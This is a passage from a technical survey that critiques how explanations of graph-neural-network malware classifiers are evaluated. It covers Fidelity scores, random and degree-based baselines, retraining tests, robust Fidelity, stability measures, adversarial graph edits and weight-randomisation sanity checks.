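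Malware classifiers show a sign of this too. In the consistency study by Shokouhinejad and colleagues, all five explainers had higher explainer accuracy with GEC, which grows one connected subgraph, than with TES. Both methods used the same edge scores and kept the same number of edges. If the scores were right and the classifier could handle fragments, GEC should have had lower accuracy, because it skips some high-scored edges. TES explanations can also contain more code, because 760 scattered edges connect up to 1,520 blocks, while 760 edges in a connected subgraph connect at most 761.

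GNNExplainer's accuracy nearly doubled, perhaps partly because GEC replaced some edges that GNNExplainer had ranked wrongly. But Integrated Gradients also gained accuracy, so connectivity is the most likely common cause. Researchers could test this by comparing random scattered edges with random connected ones. Neither set would depend on a ranking, so any difference in accuracy would come from the shape of the subgraph.

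### A default label for fragments

A classifier may also favour one label when given strange graphs. For example, *GInX-Eval* reports that the MUTAG network labelled valid toxic fragments of toxic molecules as non-toxic, and that its vectors for these fragments lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules.

A default label can give meaningless explanations good scores. Suppose a test set has 80 malicious and 20 benign programs, the classifier labels every complete program correctly, and an explainer picks edges at random. If the classifier labels every fragment malicious, the random edges have an explainer accuracy of 80% and a Fidelity- of 0.20. If it labels every fragment benign, Fidelity- is 0.80, and even an excellent explanation would look insufficient.

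| Label given to fragments | Explainer accuracy | Fidelity- | Fidelity+ | Characterization score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "malicious" | 80% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Always "benign" | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| "Malicious" for the explanation, "benign" for the rest of the program | 80% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last row is the most worrying because random edges score well above the 0.6 that Higgins and colleagues consider good. This could happen if the classifier's output depends on graph size, for example because its readout sums the block vectors.

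A simple precaution is to calculate the characterization score separately for malicious and benign programs. In each row of the table, at least one class scores 0. In the last row, malicious programs score a perfect 1, but benign programs score 0 because the explanation alone never preserves their label.

This check gives some support to the results of Higgins and colleagues. On the original CFGs, both classes scored well above 0, so a uniform default label cannot explain their scores. The results for their strongest coarsening fail the check. The malware score was 0 and the overall score was 0.501, which is about what a classifier that gave every fragment the same label would score on their almost evenly split data. A default label that affected only some fragments, perhaps a third, would be harder to detect because neither class's score would drop to 0.

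In the consistency study, labelling every fragment "malware" would give an explainer accuracy of about 81%. GNNExplainer's accuracy with TES was not much above 50% at best, so the classifier cannot have labelled nearly all of those fragments malicious. At an accuracy of 50%, it must have classified between 38% and 62% of the malware fragments as benign, depending on how it classified the benign ones. It therefore tended towards "benign" on scattered fragments, but not completely, since labelling every fragment benign would give an accuracy of only 19%.

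The classifier seems not to have defaulted to "benign" on connected subgraphs. Shokouhinejad and colleagues describe Fidelity- as generally low with GEC, and that default would have raised it to about 0.81. The classifier may still have defaulted to "malware", which would give a Fidelity- of about 0.19. An explainer that uses GEC therefore needs an accuracy clearly above 81% before the result is useful evidence about how well it ranks edges.

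The tendency to predict "benign" also casts doubt on high Fidelity+ scores. If breaking up a malware graph is enough for the model to classify it as benign, an explainer can get a high Fidelity+ score by selecting edges that hold the graph together, regardless of what the code in the blocks does.

### Random edges and edges ranked by degree

The obvious control is to run the same test with random edge scores. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) found that random explainers sometimes got better ordinary Fidelity scores than explainers that matched the known correct explanation. In *GInX-Eval*, random edges came first on one set of artificial graphs, and an explainer built to reverse the correct ranking came first on a set of graphs made from handwritten digits.

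A random baseline has to select edges the same way the test does. For TES, researchers can pick scattered edges at random. For GEC, they can give every edge a random score and use those scores to grow a connected subgraph. They also need to repeat the baseline at every share of edges tested, because a default label may affect small and large fragments differently.

Researchers could test whether an explainer's scores merely reflect the layout of the graph by comparing them with a ranking of edges by the degrees of the blocks they connect. A comparison with random edges doesn't test this. The slope that saliency computes includes the GCN's weight for each message, $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, as a factor. In the earlier example, where block A had one neighbour with degree 2 and another with degree 12, the message from the first had 2.4 times the weight of the message from the second. If both neighbours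 contained the same code, the first edge would tend to get the higher score. A ranking by $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ alone uses no information about the instructions or the trained weights, so if a gradient method does no better than this ranking, the test hasn't shown that its scores reflect anything beyond the graph's layout.

The opposite ranking, with the highest degrees first, is another useful baseline. Removing the edges around the most connected blocks tends to break up the program's graph, so this baseline shows how much Fidelity+ an explainer can gain just from breaking up the graph.

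None of the four malware studies compared earlier reports a random or degree-based baseline.

Some explainers also give many edges a score of exactly 0. *GInX-Eval* points out that once a test has removed every edge with a non-zero score, it removes the rest in an arbitrary order. If an explainer gives non-zero scores to 30% of a program's edges, the result of removing 60% of the edges depends partly on how the software breaks ties. Shokouhinejad and colleagues tested shares up to 95%, so this could affect their curves.

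### Retraining on the damaged graphs

If fragments are a problem because the classifier has never seen any, it can be trained on them. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), a method for image classifiers, removes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new classifier on the damaged images and measures its accuracy. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels contained information the classifier needed.

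*GInX-Eval* adapts this idea to graphs. For a share $t$ of the edges, it works as follows:

1. Run the explainer on every graph in the training and test sets.
2. Remove the top-ranked share $t$ of the edges from each graph.
3. Fine-tune the original classifier on the damaged training graphs, which means training it further from its existing weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test graphs.

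The GInX score is then

$$\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \mathrm{accuracy}(t)$$

A higher score means that the classifier could not make up for the missing edges. A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers whose highest-ranked edges cause the damage:

$$\mathrm{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t = 0,\, 0.1,\, \dots,\, 0.8} (1 - t)\,\big(\mathrm{GInX}(t + 0.1) - \mathrm{GInX}(t)\big)$$

EdgeRank is 0.30 if accuracy falls by 0.30 when the first 10% of edges are removed and then stays level, but only 0.06 if the entire drop happens as removal goes from 80% to 90%.

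On the *GInX-Eval* datasets, gradient methods had higher ordinary faithfulness scores than GNNExplainer, as they did on malware. After fine-tuning, the order reversed. Gradient methods had some of the lowest GInX scores on every dataset but one, and removing random edges reduced performance more than removing the edges that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. The ranking of gradient methods above GNNExplainer on malware could therefore be an artifact of the test.

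But the reversal does not prove that gradient methods are worse. The experiments used small graphs, mostly molecules and artificial patterns, and two kinds of GNN other than a GCN. On all but one dataset, removing random edges lowered accuracy about as much as removing the edges of the known correct explanation, so the test is weak evidence against any explainer.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. In the earlier ransomware example, every sample contains an encryption loop, but the classifier relies on a compiler's start-up code, so a faithful explainer highlights that code. If researchers remove the start-up code and retrain, the new classifier can learn to recognise the loop instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the faithful explanation gets a poor score. The test correctly shows that the data contains other evidence, but it doesn't show what the original classifier used.

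On MUTAG, removing 90% of the edges in the correct order reduced accuracy by 0.25 without fine-tuning and by 0.18 with it. The 0.07 difference may be the part of the drop caused by the strange graphs, but it may also partly reflect new evidence that the network learned to use.

Retraining can also leak information. Suppose an explainer highlights loops in malware and start-up code in benign programs. After removal, the malware has no loops and the benign programs have no start-up code, so a retrained classifier could identify malware by its missing loops. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work that found this kind of leak in ROAR. *GInX-Eval* is probably vulnerable too, because it fine-tunes the model on graphs from which the highlighted edges have been removed.

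Computing time is another obstacle. Testing five explainers at nine shares requires 45 rounds of fine-tuning, and each explainer has to process the training set as well as the test set. GNNExplainer would take 79 days on one graphics card to explain the 2,656 programs in the consistency study, at the speed Herath and colleagues measured. Gradient methods would be much faster. *GInX-Eval* recommends its procedure for occasional checks, not as a routine measure.

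### Removing only a few edges at a time

Another approach leaves the classifier alone and makes the damage smaller. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* replaces complete removal with random partial removal. In the notation used earlier, the two robust scores are

$$\mathrm{Fidelity}^{+}_{\alpha_1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(p_i(G_i) - \mathbb{E}\big[p_i(G_i \setminus R_{\alpha_1}(S_i))\big]\Big)$$

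$$\mathrm{Fidelity}^{-}_{\alpha_2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(p_i(G_i) - \mathbb{E}\big[p_i(S_i \cup R_{\alpha_2}(G_i \setminus S_i))\big]\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the file's true label, $R_\alpha$ selects each edge at random with probability $\alpha$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many random selections. The researchers used 50 selections and set $\alpha_1$ to 0.1 and $\alpha_2$ to 0.9. For a program with 15,200 edges and a 760-edge explanation, robust Fidelity+ removes about 76 of the explanation's edges in each selection. Robust Fidelity- keeps the whole explanation and about 12,996 of the other 14,440 edges. Setting $\alpha_1$ to 1 and $\alpha_2$ to 0 gives the ordinary scores.

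The researchers justify small removals with a simple model of how a classifier goes wrong. They assume its chance of giving the best possible answer is $(1/(d+1))^\delta$, where $d$ is the number of edge changes separating the graph from a typical one and $\delta$ measures how fragile the classifier is. With an illustrative $\delta$ of 0.1, the chance is 65% after 76 changes and 38% after 14,440. Their proof covers tasks where a small pattern decides each class, which are much simpler than malware detection.

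To test the scores, the researchers gradually corrupted the known correct explanation for each graph by deleting some correct edges and adding wrong ones. They then checked whether the score got steadily worse as the explanation got further from the correct one. A perfect Fidelity+ would have a correlation of −1 with this distance, and a perfect Fidelity- would have a correlation of +1.

| Network and data | Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ | Fidelity- | Robust Fidelity- |
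|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |

MUTAG contains real molecules, and the other three datasets are artificial. For the GCN, the robust scores were close to perfect, while the ordinary ones were unreliable on everything except BA-2Motifs. On Tree-Grid with a graph isomorphism network (GIN), another kind of GNN, both scores ranked the explanations backwards. The researchers suspect that the GIN had generalised poorly on that task. A backwards ranking could go unnoticed in malware classification, because nobody has a correct explanation to compare with.

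This experiment also measures how far explanations are from a human definition of the correct one. Zheng and colleagues object that such definitions reflect how people understand the data and may not match how a model decides. The objection is weaker for the artificial graphs, where an accurate network has little to rely on except the planted pattern. It is stronger for molecules, because a network may predict toxicity from features other than those a chemist would identify.

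CFGs pose a further problem for this method because some have barely enough edges to connect all their blocks. The BODMAS samples average 63,200 blocks and 66,000 edges, and connecting 63,200 blocks takes at least 63,199 edges. With a 5% explanation, robust Fidelity- removes a tenth of the other edges, or about 6,270 in a program of that size. The remaining 59,730 edges leave the graph in at least 3,470 separate pieces. Robust Fidelity+ removes only about 330 edges from the same program, so it damages the graph far less.

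Removing only a few edges can also make the test too easy to pass. If a malware label never changes when a random tenth of a program's edges is removed, robust Fidelity- is close to 0 for every explanation, including a random one. An explanation can then pass even if its edges alone are far from enough to produce the label.

### Training the classifier for random damage

F-Fidelity combines fine-tuning with partial removal. Zheng and colleagues first fine-tune the classifier on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share $\beta$ of the whole. They then run the robust test but never remove more than that share. Applied to a graph with $M$ edges and an explanation of $s$ edges, the limits are

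$$\alpha^{+} = \min\!\left(\alpha^{+}_{0},\; \frac{\beta M}{s}\right), \qquad \alpha^{-} = \min\!\left(\alpha^{-}_{0},\; \frac{\beta M}{M - s}\right)$$

Here $\alpha^{+}_{0}$ and $\alpha^{-}_{0}$ are the removal rates the researchers would otherwise use. Both are shares removed, whereas $\alpha_2$ in the earlier robust score is a share kept. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a test on a program with 15,200 edges can remove at most 1,520. It could remove an entire 760-edge explanation, but only about 10.5% of the other edges.

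The random damage does not depend on any explainer, so it cannot leak an explainer's choices into the classifier, and one round of fine-tuning works for every explainer. Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity on explainers that they had made worse in controlled steps, so they knew the correct ranking beforehand. F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures did on images, time series and text.

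The remaining weakness is that the scores describe the fine-tuned classifier rather than the original. Training with random parts of the input missing encourages a network to rely on more of the evidence, because any single piece might be absent. An edge that was essential to the original classifier may therefore matter less to the fine-tuned one. Malware researchers could avoid this mismatch by deploying the fine-tuned classifier and explaining its predictions, provided it still detects malware well enough.

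### When the evidence occurs twice

A low Fidelity+ may mean that the classifier has a second source of evidence, like the earlier classifier that reacts to either encryption or password theft.

Symbolic execution can also create exact copies of code in the graph. For example, a decryption function with three callers can appear three times. If an explanation highlights one copy and the test removes it, two remain and the label may not change, even though the explanation correctly identified code that the classifier reacts to.

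*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) defines the degree of faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, much like the characterization score. It proves that for some tasks, the smallest subgraph that determines the class has a faithfulness of 0. In the decryption example, a single copy would be sufficient but not at all necessary, so it would score 0. An explanation would need to include all three copies to score high.

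A short explanation that shows one copy may be enough for an analyst who wants to confirm an alert, but an analyst who wants to know what would have to change for the alert to disappear needs a complete explanation that shows all three.

Researchers can look for redundancy by removing more and more edges. *GInX-Eval* notes that accuracy may not change while some of the correlated edges remain, then drop suddenly once they are all gone. In its MUTAG experiments, a fine-tuned network was still 85% accurate after random changes to half the edges, which suggests a great deal of redundancy. However, large removals also produce the strangest graphs, so a sudden drop could come from either the loss of the last correlated edges or the strangeness of the graph.

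Robust Fidelity+ avoids testing the model on strange graphs, but it is worse than ordinary Fidelity+ at detecting edges that can substitute for each other. Suppose an explanation contains two edges, either of which is enough for the label. Removing both changes the label, so ordinary Fidelity+ is 1. If the robust test removes each edge independently with probability 0.1, both disappear in only 1% of trials, and the score is 0.01. If both edges were essential, removing either one would change the label, and the score would be 0.19.

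CFGs allow a better remedy for exact copies. Software can find blocks with identical instructions and group their edges, so that a test removes all copies of a function together. This would not help with evidence that is redundant but not identical, such as the encryption and password-stealing routines.

### Testing the scores on explanations known to be wrong

Switching to another score does not by itself solve the problem. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs*, showed that existing faithfulness scores are not interchangeable. This leaves open which scores would catch an explanation that is definitely wrong.

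Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) answered this question in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* by deliberately producing such explanations. They used self-explainable GNNs, in which one part of the network selects a subgraph and another predicts the label from it. In their simplest dataset, each graph contains red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node. The correct label depends on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones.

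The first part of a network can learn to count the red and blue nodes, then select the green node for one label and the violet node for the other. The second part can then predict the label from the selected node's colour alone. The network is always right, but its explanation is always a green or violet node. Both nodes appear in every graph, so they cannot be the evidence for the label.

The researchers trained three kinds of self-explainable GNN to behave like this on four datasets, mostly with little or no loss of accuracy. They then imagined an auditor who tries up to 50 changes to each graph. To test sufficiency, the auditor changes the graph outside the explanation and rejects the explanation if the label ever changes. To test necessity, the auditor changes the explanation itself and rejects it if the label ever stays the same. Since all the explanations were wrong by design, a good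 test would reject nearly all of them. The table gives the lowest and highest rejection rates across the three networks.

| Data | Fidelity+ | Fidelity- | Robust Fidelity- | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 15–27% | 12–32% | 0–11% | 48–49% |
| Handwritten digits | 38–58% | 65–93% | 99% | 100% |
| Molecules (MUTAG) | 4–5% | 21–70% | 70–75% | 94–97% |
| Sentences | 9–44% | 8–51% | 4–14% | 49–62% |

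No ordinary or robust score worked on every dataset. Robust Fidelity- caught 99% of the wrong explanations on handwritten digits but at most 14% on sentences. The same weakness may affect SimOAR, a variant of OAR, which evaluates explanations by their adversarial robustness. Azzolin and colleagues did not test SimOAR directly, but they put it in the same category because it also removes edges at random to test sufficiency.

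The last column is their own measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It keeps the explanation $S$, restores different parts of the rest of the graph and records the largest change in the prediction:

$$\mathrm{EST}(S, G) = \max_{S \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(\hat{y}(G), \hat{y}(G')\big)$$

Here $d$ measures how different two predictions are, and $G'$ is any graph that contains the explanation and lies within the original. If $S$ determines the label, no choice of $G'$ should change that label. The software can try only a sample of these graphs, and trying more of them raised the rejection rate to about 65% in the researchers' follow-up test.

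EST can also reject faithful explanations, because some of the partly restored graphs are themselves out-of-distribution. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms in exchange for catching more wrong explanations. EST also cannot detect padding, meaning irrelevant edges in an explanation that already contains the real evidence. This is a serious gap for malware tests that require an explanation to contain 10% of the blocks even if only one matters.

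These results do not transfer directly to the explainers used on malware. A post-hoc explainer is separate from the classifier and cannot pass it a hidden signal in the same way. But GNNExplainer's loss favors any mask that makes the classifier reproduce its original label. If the classifier behaves erratically on fragments, the search could settle on edges that happen to produce that label in isolation, even though the classifier did not use them in the complete program. That explanation would get an excellent Fidelity- score. EST might expose the problem by restoring other code and checking whether the label holds, unless the classifier's default label for fragments is the same as the original. For example, if the classifier labels every partial graph malicious, any explanation of a malware file passes.

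### What malware researchers have tried

GEC is the only one of these remedies used in the malware studies compared earlier, and it addresses only connectivity. Shokouhinejad and colleagues did not retrain the classifier or compute robust Fidelity scores. Higgins and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they used the strongest available explainability metrics, which included the characterization score. That score inherits every weakness of ordinary Fidelity+ and Fidelity-. They also used TES, so their classifier had to label scattered fragments.

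Random and degree-based baselines would be the easiest to add because they need no training or explainer. Fine-tuning the classifier once on randomly damaged CFGs would take more work, but it would show whether gradient methods still outperform GNNExplainer after the classifier has learned to handle incomplete programs.

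## Do the attributions hold when the graph, the explainer or the model's weights change?

Fidelity scores measure one explainer's output for one trained classifier on a fixed set of graphs. They do not show whether an explanation would stay the same after a trivial change to the program, a second run of the explainer or a switch to a different explainer. If the highlighted code changes each time, an analyst has little reason to believe any one explanation.

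Stability alone does not show that an explanation is faithful. An explainer that ignores the classifier and ranks edges by their position in the file will give the same ranking on every run and nearly the same ranking after a small edit, but it is useless for explaining the classifier. A faithful explanation should change if a small edit makes the classifier rely on password theft instead of encryption. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, therefore treat faithfulness and stability as separate properties and derive upper bounds on how badly an explainer can violate each.

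### The consistency test

The consistency study by Shokouhinejad and colleagues takes its name from a test of stability on malware CFGs. It works as follows:

1. Make 20 copies of a program's graph. Remove random blocks from ten of them and random edges from the other ten.
2. Discard any copy that changes the classifier's label, or whose graph vector (the output of the readout) is no longer similar to the original's.
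3. Compute the explainer's Fidelity+ and Fidelity- on each remaining copy.
4. Record the range of each score over the copies.

The number of blocks or edges to remove is

$$|S| = \lceil \log |X| + p\,|X| \rceil$$

Here $X$ is the set of all blocks or all edges, and the researchers set $p$ to 0.01. For a graph with 20,000 edges, $p\,|X|$ is 200 and the natural logarithm of $|X|$ is 9.9, so each copy loses 210 edges. The researchers do not specify the base of the logarithm, and base 10 would give 205. The logarithm raises the loss well above 1% in small graphs, and a graph with 100 edges would lose six.

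Removing blocks does more damage than removing edges. A malware program of average size in the PMML collection has 14,200 blocks and 24,000 edges. Copies made by removing edges lose 251 edges, while copies made by removing blocks lose 152 blocks, all the instructions in them, and about 510 edges.

The second step contains what looks like an error. The researchers want the graph vectors to stay similar, but their condition for keeping a copy $G'$ of a graph $G$ is

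$$\cos\big(\phi(G), \phi(G')\big) < \tau$$

where $\phi$ gives the graph vector and $\tau$ runs from 0.01 to 0.03. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The printed condition would therefore discard an exact copy of the program and keep only copies that look very different to the classifier. It makes sense only if the researchers meant cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity. A threshold of 0.01 would then require a similarity above 0.99. The description of the experiment repeats the wording, so the mistake is not confined to the formula.

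For the copies $G'_i$ that remain, the range of Fidelity+ is

$$\Delta^{+} = \max_i \mathrm{Fidelity}^{+}(G'_i) - \min_i \mathrm{Fidelity}^{+}(G'_i)$$

and $\Delta^{-}$ is the same calculation for Fidelity-. Smaller ranges count as more consistent.

Shokouhinejad and colleagues plot these ranges as bands around the Fidelity curves for connected subgraphs built with GEC. The Fidelity+ bands were generally narrow and the Fidelity- bands somewhat wider. The researchers conclude that the explanations are reasonably stable, particularly those from Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and saliency, but they don't report the widths of the bands as numbers.

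They also do not report how many copies passed the second step, which makes the bands hard to interpret. Adding copies can widen a range but never narrow it, so a band based on three copies will tend to be narrower than one based on 20. Averaging over files can also hide changes. Suppose removing the explanation changes the label for files 1 to 50 out of 100 in one set of copies, and for files 51 to 100 in another. Average Fidelity+ is 0.5 for both sets, although the result has reversed for every file.

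### The same scores from different edges

A larger problem is that the test compares the explanations' scores, not the edges they highlight. For the earlier classifier, which reacts to either an encryption edge or a password-stealing edge, GNNExplainer might highlight the encryption edge on the original graph and the password-stealing edge on a copy that has lost one unrelated edge. Fidelity- is 0 both times because either edge alone reproduces the label, and Fidelity+ is 0 both times because removing one edge leaves the other in place. The test counts this as perfect consistency because both scores have a range of zero, even though the two explanations have no edge in common.

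The Jaccard index would detect this. For two explanation subgraphs with edge sets $S$ and $S'$, it is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either set:

$$J(S, S') = \frac{|S \cap S'|}{|S \cup S'|}$$

The Jaccard overlap of two explanations is the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. In the example it is 0. If two explanations of 760 edges each share 380, it is 380/1,140, or 0.33. Researchers comparing a program with an edited copy should count only edges that exist in both graphs, since an explainer cannot select an edge that the edit deleted.

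The index also needs to be compared with the value expected by chance. In a program with 15,200 edges, two random selections of 5% share about 38 edges on average, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.03. Two random selections of 95% give an index of about 0.90. A high value is therefore good evidence of stability only when the explanations are small.

Another option is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the positions of all the edges in two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It can be misleading here because it gives every edge equal weight, while an analyst looks only at the top of the ranking. The table shows invented cases for 15,200 edges.

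| How the two rankings differ | Jaccard index of the top 5% | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The top 5% is identical and the rest is in random order | 1 | 0.14 |
| The top 5% and the next 5% have swapped places | 0 | 0.9985 |
| Both rankings are random | About 0.03 | About 0 |

The case in the top row could easily occur in practice. If most edges in a program have scores close to zero, tiny numerical differences determine their order, and a low correlation may be only noise. The case in the middle row is worse, because the correlation is almost perfect even though the explanation has changed completely.

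Shokouhinejad and colleagues took the idea of consistency from *On the Consistency of GNN Explainability Methods* (2023), in which Hajiramezanali, Maleki and colleagues did compare the explanations themselves. They call an explainer consistent if it produces similar explanations for graphs with minor structural changes that do not alter the prediction. They measure this with a metric based on the Fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which looks for the best match between the nodes of two graphs based on the nodes' contents and connections. They found that existing explainers did poorly on this metric.

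Matching by content helps when a CFG contains several copies of the same function. If an explanation moves from one copy to another, the Jaccard index falls to 0, although the analyst would be reading the same instructions. A distance based on content and structure would treat the two explanations as nearly the same.

### Running the explainer again, or using another one

Some explainers select different edges when they are rerun on the same graph. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) ran each explainer five times on the same graphs and compared the six top-ranked edges using SHD, presumably the structural Hamming distance, which usually counts edges that appear in one set but not the other. On the artificial Tree-Grid dataset, the average distance was 4.39 for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer. If SHD is defined in the usual way,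 GNNExplainer replaced about two of its six edges from one run to the next. Adding a training objective that aligns the network's internal vectors reduced the distances to 2.13 and 0.13.

Saliency and guided backpropagation use no random numbers, so a second run on the same graph gives the same scores apart from rounding. This repeatability is convenient for an analyst, but it does not show that the scores are right.

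Different explainers can disagree far more than two runs of the same one. Li, Geisler and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, tested several on artificial graphs where the label of each node depends on a planted pattern, such as a house. They took the top 25% of edges and computed the Jaccard index with the pattern. These are the results for one dataset, with about 299 nodes and 970 edges:

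| Explainer | Overlap with the planted pattern |
|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.711 |
| GradCAM | 0.708 |
| PGExplainer | 0.648 |
| SubgraphX | 0.532 |
| Random scores | 0.170 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.134 |

Li and colleagues do not report how much the explainers' results overlapped, but these figures imply that the average overlap between GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients is at most 0.42. This is because one minus the Jaccard index obeys the triangle inequality, so two explanations at very different distances from the pattern must also be some distance apart.

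This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one on malware, where Integrated Gradients did best and GNNExplainer worst. The two experiments measured different things, since Li and colleagues checked the explanations against a known pattern and labelled single nodes instead of whole graphs. Still, an explainer's good result on one task is weak evidence about how it will do on another.

For malware, the only evidence on whether explainers agree is a figure. In it, Shokouhinejad and colleagues show the top 5% of edges chosen by Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and RankFusion on one malicious CFG, but they do not calculate the overlap. The rankings from Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation cannot be identical, because RankFusion would then have matched their accuracy instead of beating both, but how many top edges the two share is unknown.

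### Small edits that keep the prediction

The consistency test removes edges at random, which is a mild perturbation. Li and colleagues instead searched for the graph edits that would damage an explanation most without changing the classifier's prediction. They targeted PGExplainer partly because it was the least unstable explainer in an earlier benchmark.

Their method, GXAttack, can add or remove edges. It gives every possible edit a probability and adjusts the probabilities by gradient ascent to increase

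$$\sum_c p_c(G) \ln p_c(\hat{G}) + \beta\,\big(1 - \cos(m, \hat{m})\big)$$

Here $\hat{G}$ is the edited graph, $p_c$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$, and $m$ and $\hat{m}$ are PGExplainer's edge scores before and after the edits. The first term rewards edits that preserve the prediction, and the second rewards edits that change the explanation. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.1. Finally, GXAttack draws a small number of edits from the edit probabilities, usually with a limit of 15. The search requires full knowledge of the classifier and the explainer.

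On the same dataset as before, averaged over five trials, PGExplainer's overlap with the planted pattern started at 0.641 and changed as follows:

| Edits | Average number | Overlap afterwards | Labels changed | Cosine similarity of the edge scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GXAttack | 5.6 | 0.375 | 0.2% | 0.975 |
| Random additions and removals | 15 | 0.638 | 1.1% | 0.945 |
| Random rewiring near the node | 16 | 0.045 | 19.9% | 0.941 |

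Fifteen random edits barely changed the explanation, while fewer than six chosen ones removed over 40% of its overlap with the pattern. Random rewiring damaged the explanation most, but it also changed a fifth of the labels. Across all seven datasets, GXAttack reduced the overlap by 0.088 to 0.267, with an average of at most about seven edits. An explainer that passes a test with random edits can therefore still be easy to mislead with a few chosen ones.

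The edits also worked against explainers that GXAttack had not targeted. GNNExplainer's overlap fell from 0.711 to 0.397 and GradCAM's from 0.708 to 0.397.

The table's last column shows that cosine similarity can also be a misleading measure of stability. It was highest for GXAttack, even though random edits left the explanation's accuracy almost unchanged. By cosine similarity alone, the successful attack would look like the least harmful of the three.

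Even a faithful explanation should have changed somewhat if the edits altered how the classifier weighted its inputs, and they may have. GXAttack hardly ever changed a label, but on this dataset it shifted the probability of the predicted class by 0.14 on average. The graphs had at most about a thousand nodes, so the size of the effect on a CFG with tens of thousands of blocks is unknown.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

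An explanation of a trained classifier should depend on what the classifier has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a direct way to test this on image classifiers:

1. Compute the explanation for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the network's learned weights with random ones, which destroys what it has learned.
3. Compute the explanation for the same image again.
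4. Measure how similar the two explanations are.

If the explanations stay nearly the same after the network's learned weights are replaced, the explainer is not responding to what the network learned. The researchers replaced the weights in stages, from the output layer down to the input, and also one layer at a time. In a second check, they trained a copy of the network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared its explanations with those of the properly trained network.

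Ordinary gradients, the basis of saliency, passed both checks. Guided backpropagation failed because its explanations hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised, on every network and dataset they tried. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes guided backpropagation as essentially an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture, not edges in a graph. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues that fits this description, in which guided backpropagation seems to recover part of the input instead of explaining the network.

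Integrated Gradients explanations still looked like the original image after several layers' weights were randomized, and a rank correlation that ignored the signs of the scores stayed high. With signs included, the correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the explanations resemble the image because the formula multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. A bright digit on a black background therefore remains visible in the explanation whatever the gradients are.

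This cause does not apply to edge scores. With an all-zero edge mask as the baseline, every edge goes from 0 to 1, so the multiplication affects them all equally. But the graph's structure can still affect the scores in another way, because the GCN's degree weights do not depend on training. Edges between blocks with few neighbours may therefore keep high scores after the trained weights are gone.

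### Disputes over the check

An explainer can pass the weight-randomisation check without being faithful. Random scores would pass because they change every time. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) similarly argues that noisy explanations can do well because they contain a random component. It also argues that randomising a network from the top down leaves some statistics of its activations largely intact, so a clean explanation should stay somewhat similar to the original. On this view, moderate similarity is no reason to reject an explainer.

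The check has no fixed pass mark either. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020), randomising only the last layer gave a rank correlation of 0.30 for both ordinary gradients and Integrated Gradients, and 0.49 for a method that removes one feature at a time. None of these is close to 1, but whether 0.49 is too high is a matter of judgement.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions the finding that guided backpropagation fails the sanity check. Its experiments used images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed this version of the check. They highlighted the object that determined the label, and their results were visibly different for a random network. The outcome of the check therefore depends on the images. A CFG with thousands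 of blocks, only some of which affect the label, may be more like these images than like a photograph of a single bird.

### What this means for malware graphs

Researchers have begun to apply such checks to GNNs. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for inspecting weather and ocean models, includes sanity checks of Integrated Gradients. The scores it checks are for inputs such as the temperature at a particular place, so the checks do not test edge attributions.

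The consistency study does not include a randomised-weights check, although guided backpropagation is one of RankFusion's two inputs. If guided backpropagation is also insensitive to the trained weights on CFGs, part of RankFusion's ranking depends on the program and hardly at all on the classifier. Its good Fidelity scores on malware are some evidence against this but don't rule it out. For example, guided backpropagation might give high scores to blocks with unusually large values in their vectors, and removing those blocks could change the label that many classifiers assign, even classifiers that had learned quite different things.

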